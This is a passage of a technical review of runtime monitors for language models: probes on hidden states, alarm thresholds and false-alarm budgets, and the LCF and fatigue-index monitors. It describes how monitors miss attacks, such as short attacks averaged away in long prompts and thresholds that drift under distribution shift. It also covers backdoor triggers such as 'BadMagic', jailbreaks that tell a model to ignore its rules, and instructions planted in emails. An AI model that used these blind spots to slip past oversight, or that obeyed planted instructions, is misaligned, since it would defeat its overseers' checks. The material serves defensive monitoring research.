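One configuration, Gemma in 16-bit floating point (fp16), failed completely because the model's hidden states exceeded the largest number the format can hold. Every value the study recorded from the middle layer upward was invalid. In most software, comparing an invalid number with a threshold returns "false", so an alarm that fires above a threshold would never go off. The monitor should check for invalid values and report them as a fault.

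### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

The best evidence on how internal monitors behave in production comes from probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained these probes on hidden states from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes classify harmful requests and don't measure context use, so their error rates don't show how well LUMINA or ReDeEP would work. The way they failed is still relevant, because measures of context use also have to combine scores from many tokens.

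The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts. For the tests on long prompts, they surrounded requests with code repositories, and the harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
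| Same type, but using the highest-scoring tokens at run time | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Highest-scoring tokens in training and use | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Highest average in a 10-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Averaging the token scores hides a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1. The average is 3 in a 150-token prompt, but −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

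Taking the highest score solves that problem, but gives longer prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Averaging over a short window helps because a single odd token counts for less.

Training on long prompts worked about as well as the window, but Kramár and colleagues report that it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither repair solved the problems caused by the other shifts. The window probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as narratives.

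Measures of context use have similar problems with length. Lookback Lens averages attention over the document's tokens, so a longer document can lower its ratio. Suppose a head gives half its attention to "Peru" in the document and spreads the other half over 20 answer tokens. The lookback ratio is 0.09 with a 200-token document and 0.001 with a 20,000-token document, although the head attends to "Peru" just as strongly in both. A classifier trained on short documents could easily misclassify the low ratio as a failure to use the context. An operator should test a measure on documents as long as the longest ones the system retrieves, and check for both false alarms and missed errors.

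Kramár and colleagues also reduced costs by combining a probe with a language model. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars were wide, and it cost roughly one fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. A RAG system could similarly use a one-pass signal and do LUMINA's second run only for uncertain answers. In the earlier example, doing the second run on 8% of requests would add an average of 180 tokens per request instead of 2,250.

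### A model update can shift the baseline

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models on questions about health, economics, law and psychology. They trained some versions with eight relevant documents before each question and others with none. They then gave both kinds helpful documents and measured, for each layer, the largest share of attention that any head placed on those documents.

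The versions trained with documents gave more attention to the context in all four subjects, mainly in the middle layers, which were also the most useful for Lookback Lens. Fine-tuning a model on retrieved documents could therefore raise the numbers its monitor uses.

The rise may reflect a real change in behaviour. In a related test that varied how many of the eight training documents were relevant, models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test document supported the correct answer, but worse when it supported a wrong answer or when there was no document. Training only the attention heads made models more vulnerable to misleading documents than training only the feed-forward blocks did.

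Higher attention after an update doesn't mean that the answers have become more reliable. If unsupported answers also score higher than before, an alarm for low attention will miss more of them. Suppose the scores of unsupported answers follow a bell curve and the alarm catches half of these answers. If every score rises by one standard deviation and the threshold stays the same, the alarm will catch only 16%.

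Uzunoglu and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions with each other, so their attention results don't show how much either differed from the original model. An operator can measure that difference directly by scoring a fixed set of questions with known sources before and after each update. The set should include misleading documents, because a model that has become more dependent on its context may look better on every other case.

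## Setting alarm thresholds, and what existing runtime monitors achieved

AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, but an alarm must either fire or not fire on each one. The operator must therefore combine an answer's token scores into one number, choose a threshold for that number, and decide what happens when the number crosses it.

### From token scores to one decision

The simplest rule raises an alarm as soon as any part of the answer scores worse than a fixed threshold. It flags the same answers as checking the worst score in the finished answer against that threshold, but it can stop the model partway through. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested this rule on mathematics problems and harmful conversations (*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, 2026).

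Longer answers give this rule more chances to raise a false alarm, as happened with the Gemini probes on long prompts. If each sentence of a good answer has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, a ten-sentence answer has a 40% chance of raising a false alarm when the sentences are independent, and anywhere from 5% to 50% when they aren't. The operator can avoid this problem by setting the threshold from the worst sentence score in each of a set of known-good answers.

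### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a system answers a million requests, 2% of the answers are bad, and that an alarm flags 60% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. It then flags 12,000 of the 20,000 bad answers and 49,000 of the 980,000 good ones, so only about one in five flagged answers is bad.

Most measures of context use would catch fewer than 60% of bad answers at a 5% false-alarm rate. Catching 60% requires an AUROC of about 0.91 if the scores of good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width. The table compares a score with that AUROC to one with an AUROC of 0.75, which is closer to what LUMINA and ReDeEP reached on RAGTruth.

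| AUROC | Good answers flagged | Bad answers caught | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.91 | 5% | 60% | 12,000 | 49,000 | 20% |
| 0.91 | 1% | 33% | 6,700 | 9,800 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 24% | 4,900 | 49,000 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 9% | 1,700 | 9,800 | 15% |

This problem is hard to see on benchmarks because they contain so many bad answers. About 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are unsupported, and at that rate the alarm in the first row would be right 87% of the time.

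### Setting the threshold on known-good answers

The false-alarm budget is the share of good answers that the operator is willing to flag. If the budget is 5%, a threshold chosen so that five of 100 known-good answers exceed it can still flag more than 5% of good answers in use, because those 100 answers might have unusually low scores by chance.

Schirmer and colleagues describe a correction that keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on average. If $k$ of $n$ known-good answers trigger the alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

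$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \text{budget}$$

With 100 answers and a 5% budget, $k$ can be at most 4. That budget requires at least 19 known-good answers, because with fewer, even $k=0$ exceeds it. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of answers the operator might have collected, so any one set can still produce a threshold that is too low.

An operator who wants 95% confidence that a particular threshold stays within its false-alarm budget needs more known-good answers, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates how many. The most cautious threshold the data can supply is the highest known-good score. Its false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all $m$ known-good scores fall outside the top 5% of good scores, which has probability $0.95^m$. That probability first drops below 5% at 59 answers. A 10% budget requires 29 answers, and the same formula gives 299 for a 1% budget.

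These are minimum numbers, and an alarm set with so few cases will miss many bad answers. With 59 cases, the only safe threshold is the highest of the 59 scores, which on average 1.7% of good answers exceed, about a third of the 5% the operator allows. In one of Gao's tests with 372 known-good cases, the threshold for a 5% limit was the 12th highest score, which 3% of the cases exceeded.

The cases must also be independent. Fifty-nine sentences from one long answer won't do, and neither will 59 questions about the same document.

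Collecting known-good answers normally requires people to check each answer against its documents. If bad answers are rare, the operator can reasonably set the threshold using recent unchecked traffic instead. For example, when 2% of answers are bad, a threshold that flags 5% of all answers can flag at most 5.1% of the good ones. The operator still needs labelled bad answers to measure how many the alarm catches.

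### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm can stop the answer, send it to a stronger checker or ask a person to review it. Each response fixes some bad answers and spoils some good ones. Let $r$ be the chance that it fixes a bad answer and $d$ the chance that it spoils a good one. If a share $p$ of the flagged answers are bad, the response does more good than harm when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Suppose the system responds to an alarm by fetching new documents and rewriting the answer, which fixes half of the bad answers and spoils a tenth of the good ones. Rewriting then fixes more answers than it spoils only if more than 17% of the flagged answers are bad. With a 5% false-alarm budget, the alarm with an AUROC of 0.91 fixes 6,000 answers and spoils 4,900. The alarm with an AUROC of 0.75 fixes about 2,450 and also spoils 4,900, so it does more harm than good.

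*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) uses the same break-even formula for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. On HotpotQA, where the agents succeeded 57% to 70% of the time without help, acting on predicted failures never improved the results, and one model's success rate fell by 25 to 30 percentage points. The formula predicted a benefit only on a set of household tasks, where the agent's 89% failure rate was above the break-even rate of 82%.

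*RESCUE* (2026), a study of alarms for robots, found that with the same alarm, switching from stopping and resetting the robot to a scripted recovery cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, none of the alarms was clearly better than never intervening in the two main tests. A deliberately meaningless alarm beat random alarms in all four of the study's settings, so beating random alarms is a very weak test.

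When most alarms are false, a second check is often the most sensible response. In the example with 12,000 true and 49,000 false alarms, a checker that confirms 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones would leave 10,800 true and 4,900 false, so 69% of the remaining alarms would be true. This assumes the checker doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first monitor. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that combining a probe with a language-model checker typically matched the performance of the checker alone with a half to a third of the compute.

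### Why a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm

AUROC counts every pair of one good and one bad answer equally, but the performance of an alarm that is allowed few false positives depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring good answers. Suppose that six of 100 good answers score higher than every bad answer, and the other 94 score lower than every bad answer. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags at most five good answers must be above every bad answer's score, so the alarm catches no bad answers.

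Gao tested how much this matters for monitors that read hidden states. The monitors predicted whether a request was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse it, whether an agent would obey an instruction planted in a tool's output, and whether an agent would fail a web browser task. Gao set the thresholds using known-good cases rather than the test results, but had seen earlier results on the benchmarks used for the first two tests. The monitors in the first two rows of the table use both hidden states and the text, while those in the last two use only hidden states.

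| Test | AUROC | Caught, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget | Actual false alarms, 5% budget | Actual false alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Planted instructions (AgentDojo) | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 0% | 18.7% |
| Browser tasks (ST-WebAgentBench) | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | – | – |

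Gao required a monitor to catch at least 80% of bad cases at both budgets, and none did. The 80% requirement is a matter of judgement. With more known-good cases, the monitor in the first row would probably have caught more bad ones. Gao had only 69 known-good cases for that test, so the threshold had to be very cautious, and the alarm used less than a seventh of its 5% budget.

AUROC can also hide an improvement. On high-stakes requests, a monitor that read only the text had an AUROC of 0.940, close to the combined monitor's 0.957. But at the 5% budget, the text-only monitor caught 37.8% of the high-stakes requests, while the combined monitor caught 64.2%. A measure of context use could therefore be worth having even if it adds little to the AUROC of output confidence, and an operator should compare output confidence with and without it at the budget the system will use.

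Gao also tried training the refusal monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught more refusals (81.1% instead of 77.8%) with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% budget caught fewer refusals (57.4% instead of 71.9%). Gao ran both experiments after seeing the test results, so they are better evidence of the problem with AUROC than support for a training method.

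### When the known-good cases don't match real use

The guarantees above apply only if live requests resemble the known-good cases. On AgentDojo, Gao used 100 known-good cases to set a threshold for the 10% false-alarm budget, with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 8.9%. In testing, 14 of 75 cases (18.7%) produced false alarms. If both groups had come from the same distribution, at least this many false alarms would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test cases involved different user tasks from the known-good cases, and their scores were apparently higher.

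Hidden states weren't the cause, since the monitor that read only text had a slightly higher false-alarm rate, at 20%. The rate also depends on what counts as one case. Each case covered ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. When Gao counted only one attempt per case and reset the thresholds, the false-alarm rates were 8.8% for the text monitor and 11.8% for the combined one, though these come from only 34 cases. An operator whose system answers each question once should expect a rate closer to these than to 18.7%.

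The false alarms were also unevenly spread. At the 5% budget, the text monitor raised both of its false alarms on tasks in the messaging app Slack, where its false alarm rate was 14.3%, against 2.7% overall. Similarly, if a RAG system's summaries score higher than its answers to questions, its alarm could flag far too many summaries while staying within budget overall.

For the browser tasks, Gao had only 23 known-good cases, fewer than the 29 that a 10% budget needs, and so set no threshold. An alarm without a threshold never goes off, so reporting its false-alarm rate of zero without that explanation would be misleading.

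Schirmer and colleagues did keep their false-alarm rates within budget on both mathematics and harmful conversations, where the known-good cases came from the same datasets as the test cases. On mathematics, the alarm flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. The share it caught depended heavily on the score it used. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, it caught over 90% of Mistral 7B's wrong solutions when a separate model trained to check each step supplied the score, but only about half when the score came from Mistral's own token probabilities.

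### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints

None of those monitors measures context use. Two published monitors come closer, because they track the model's layers or its attention to the prompt while it runs.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look for unusual changes between one layer and the next. Their method, LCF, works as follows:

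1. Run the model on 200 ordinary prompts. At the last prompt token, record the vector $\delta_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$, the change from one layer's hidden state to the next.
2. Compute the mean $\mu_l$ and standard deviation $\sigma_l$ of every number in that vector.
3. For a new prompt, measure how unusual the change is at each layer: $s_l = \lVert(\delta_l-\mu_l)/\sigma_l\rVert$.
4. Put the layers' scores on a common scale and combine them into one distance from the average prompt, allowing for layers whose scores tend to rise and fall together.
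5. Withhold the answer if the distance is above the 90th percentile for the ordinary prompts.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the most weight to numbers that normally vary little. Suppose $\delta_l$ has two numbers with means of 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. A new prompt gives (5, 0.5). After division this becomes (0.5, 5), which has length 5.02. Nearly all of the score comes from the second number, although the first moved ten times as far.

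LCF needs no second run and adds less than 0.1% to the model's running time. It also makes its decision before the model writes anything.

Min and colleagues tested LCF on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, starting with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. In one example, the word "BadMagic" makes the model answer "You are stupid!" With LCF running, an average of 0.7% to 9.4% of backdoor attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. The paper's headline figures are lower for two models (4.2% instead of 9.4%, and 1.3% instead of 6.8%) because they exclude one backdoor in each that LCF mostly missed. The paper's reason is that these two models also misbehaved on ordinary prompts, but an operator who had downloaded one of them wouldn't know to exclude that backdoor.

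The other tests used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and instructions planted in emails and in questions about code. The table gives the range across models.

| Input | Flagged | False alarms on ordinary inputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jailbreak telling the model to ignore its rules | 92–100% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreak with a computer-generated string of gibberish | 66–99% | 13–22% |
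| Jailbreak using role-play | 62–100% | 13–22% |
| Harmful request in plain words | 27–92% | 13–22% |
| Planted text instruction | 100% | 13–19% |
| Planted code | 43–100% | 13–19% |

The false-alarm rates are well above the 10% target, exceeding it in 53 of the 56 backdoor tests. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation from using only 200 ordinary prompts, but random variation should produce rates below 10% about as often as above it. Step 2 is a more likely cause. When the method rescores each ordinary prompt to set the threshold, it leaves that prompt out of the final combination but seems to keep it in the means and standard deviations, which would make the ordinary prompts look slightly more normal than new ones. The threshold also has no safety margin. With 200 cases and a 10% limit on false alarms, Gao's method would use about the 13th highest score, while the 90th percentile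 is near the 20th.

These rates would be hard to accept in practice. If 2% of a million requests were attacks, and LCF caught all of them but also flagged 15% of the legitimate requests, it would withhold answers to 20,000 attacks and 147,000 legitimate requests.

### Does LCF measure context use?

The planted instructions are the test most relevant to RAG, since they arrive inside a document. But LCF flags the prompt without checking whether the model obeys, so the test can't distinguish a document whose instructions the model followed from one that just looked odd. Each planted instruction came with a label such as "[ASSISTANT INSTRUCTION]", which never appeared in the ordinary emails. A useful control would insert a harmless but equally out-of-place paragraph. Min and colleagues ruled out length as the explanation for the higher scores, because longer insertions produced smaller increases.

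LCF has no comparison run and doesn't separate the document from the rest of the prompt. It would probably flag the random documents that moved the hidden state furthest in Yeh and Li's experiments, and flagging them could help an operator notice that retrieval has failed. Nothing obvious would make it flag an ordinary question with an ordinary document that the model ignores.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, LCF's AUROC for predicting wrong answers was 0.475 to 0.580 across three models, where 0.5 is chance. The questions come without documents, so this doesn't test detection of unsupported answers in RAG. But it supports the reading that LCF detects unusual prompts, and suggests that a model can get an ordinary question wrong without LCF detecting it. Min and colleagues suggest measuring how much the layer scores vary within one prompt instead. This variation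 was clearly larger for wrong answers in Llama 3 8B, but the difference was borderline in Qwen2.5-7B and absent in Gemma 2.

They also report that jailbreaks show up most in early layers, planted instructions in middle layers and backdoors in late layers. But for planted text in questions about code, the strongest layers were late ones in three of the four models, so the results don't clearly link the middle layers to reading the document.

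An operator who tries LCF has to collect the 200 ordinary prompts from the system's own traffic. A general set of instructions didn't work for emails or code, and a RAG system that adds a new kind of document would probably need a new set of prompts.

### The fatigue index

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, monitor the answer while the model writes it. They use "cognitive fatigue" as an analogy for the way long outputs can become repetitive and lose touch with the prompt, and they stress that it makes no claim about what a model experiences. Their fatigue index combines three signals:

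$$F_t = 0.40\,(1-A_t) + 0.35\,E_t + 0.25\,D_t$$

- $A_t$ is the share of last-layer attention that goes to the first 64 tokens of the prompt.
- $E_t$ is a penalty from 0 to 1 for predictions that are too certain or too uncertain. It is zero while the entropy is between 3.8 and 5.0.
- $D_t$ is the distance between the current hidden state and the one at the last prompt token, divided by a fixed cap and limited to 1.

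If the model gives the start of the prompt 20% of its attention, its entropy is 1.9 (half the lower limit), and the distance has reached its cap, the index is $0.40\times0.8 + 0.35\times0.5 + 0.25\times1 = 0.745$.

The alarm turns on when the index, averaged over a short window, rises above 0.50, and turns off only when it falls below 0.40. If 0.50 were the only threshold, readings of 0.52, 0.48, 0.51 and 0.47 would switch the alarm on, off, on and off again, whereas with two thresholds it turns on once and stays on. In tests on OPT-2.7B, an older open model from Meta, using two thresholds cut the average number of switches per answer from about 20 to about 1.6.

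Switching on and off less often doesn't make the alarm more accurate, and this alarm may be on most of the time. The average index was between 0.81 and 0.83 on the three datasets. Since the index can't exceed 1, at least 62% of the readings must have been above 0.50. The formula produces high readings because one term alone adds 0.40, the level at which the alarm turns off, when the model gives almost no attention to the first 64 tokens. Marwah and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for these thresholds, so an operator would have to set new ones using answers known to be good.

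### What the fatigue index detects

The index separates very repetitive answers from the rest. The paper gives its AUROC on HotpotQA as 0.95, 0.978 and 0.976 in different places. Entropy alone reached 0.954, so by the two higher figures the internal signals added about 0.02. Repetition makes the next word easy to predict, which lowers entropy, so part of this separation is almost guaranteed. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge this overlap.

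Attention to the prompt is the only one of the three signals that resembles a measure of context use, and on its own it did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.307. The model tended to attend more to the start of the prompt when its answers were repetitive, although the index is built on the assumption that it attends less. Marwah and colleagues still give this signal the largest weight, arguing that attention reflects how well the model follows instructions, but they didn't test that here.

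Even a well-behaved version of this signal would be a poor guide to whether the model used a document. In a typical RAG prompt, the first 64 tokens might contain only instructions, and they include the first token, which often receives high attention regardless of its content. The signal also comes from the last layer, and in Lookback Lens the last four layers were the least useful for detecting unsupported text.

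The index gives little early warning. Its correlation with repetition was 0.82 to 0.86 over the whole answer, but only about 0.4 over the first 20 tokens. The tests stopped at 120 tokens, which is short for a study of long outputs. Marwah and colleagues state that the index doesn't cover hallucinations or factual errors, and that its weights and limits may not suit other models. It is best thought of as a repetition detector, which would not flag a fluent answer that states the wrong drug dose.

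### No results from live systems

No published study seems to report how often a context-use alarm was right on live traffic. Yu and colleagues tried their prototype server on only 100 requests, and the probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini detect misuse rather than context use. Gao was the most careful about thresholds but didn't measure the effort of reviewing alarms or the harm of blocking answers.

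An operator could run such a trial without affecting users by recording the alarms but not acting on them. People would then need to check samples of both the flagged and the unflagged answers, because the missed errors are all among the unflagged ones. The unflagged sample has to be large. In the example of a million requests, 8,000 of the 939,000 unflagged answers are bad, so checking 1,000 of them would find only eight or nine. Even if the number of true alarms were known exactly, an estimate from that sample could easily put the share of bad answers caught anywhere from 53% to 69%, when the true figure is 60%.
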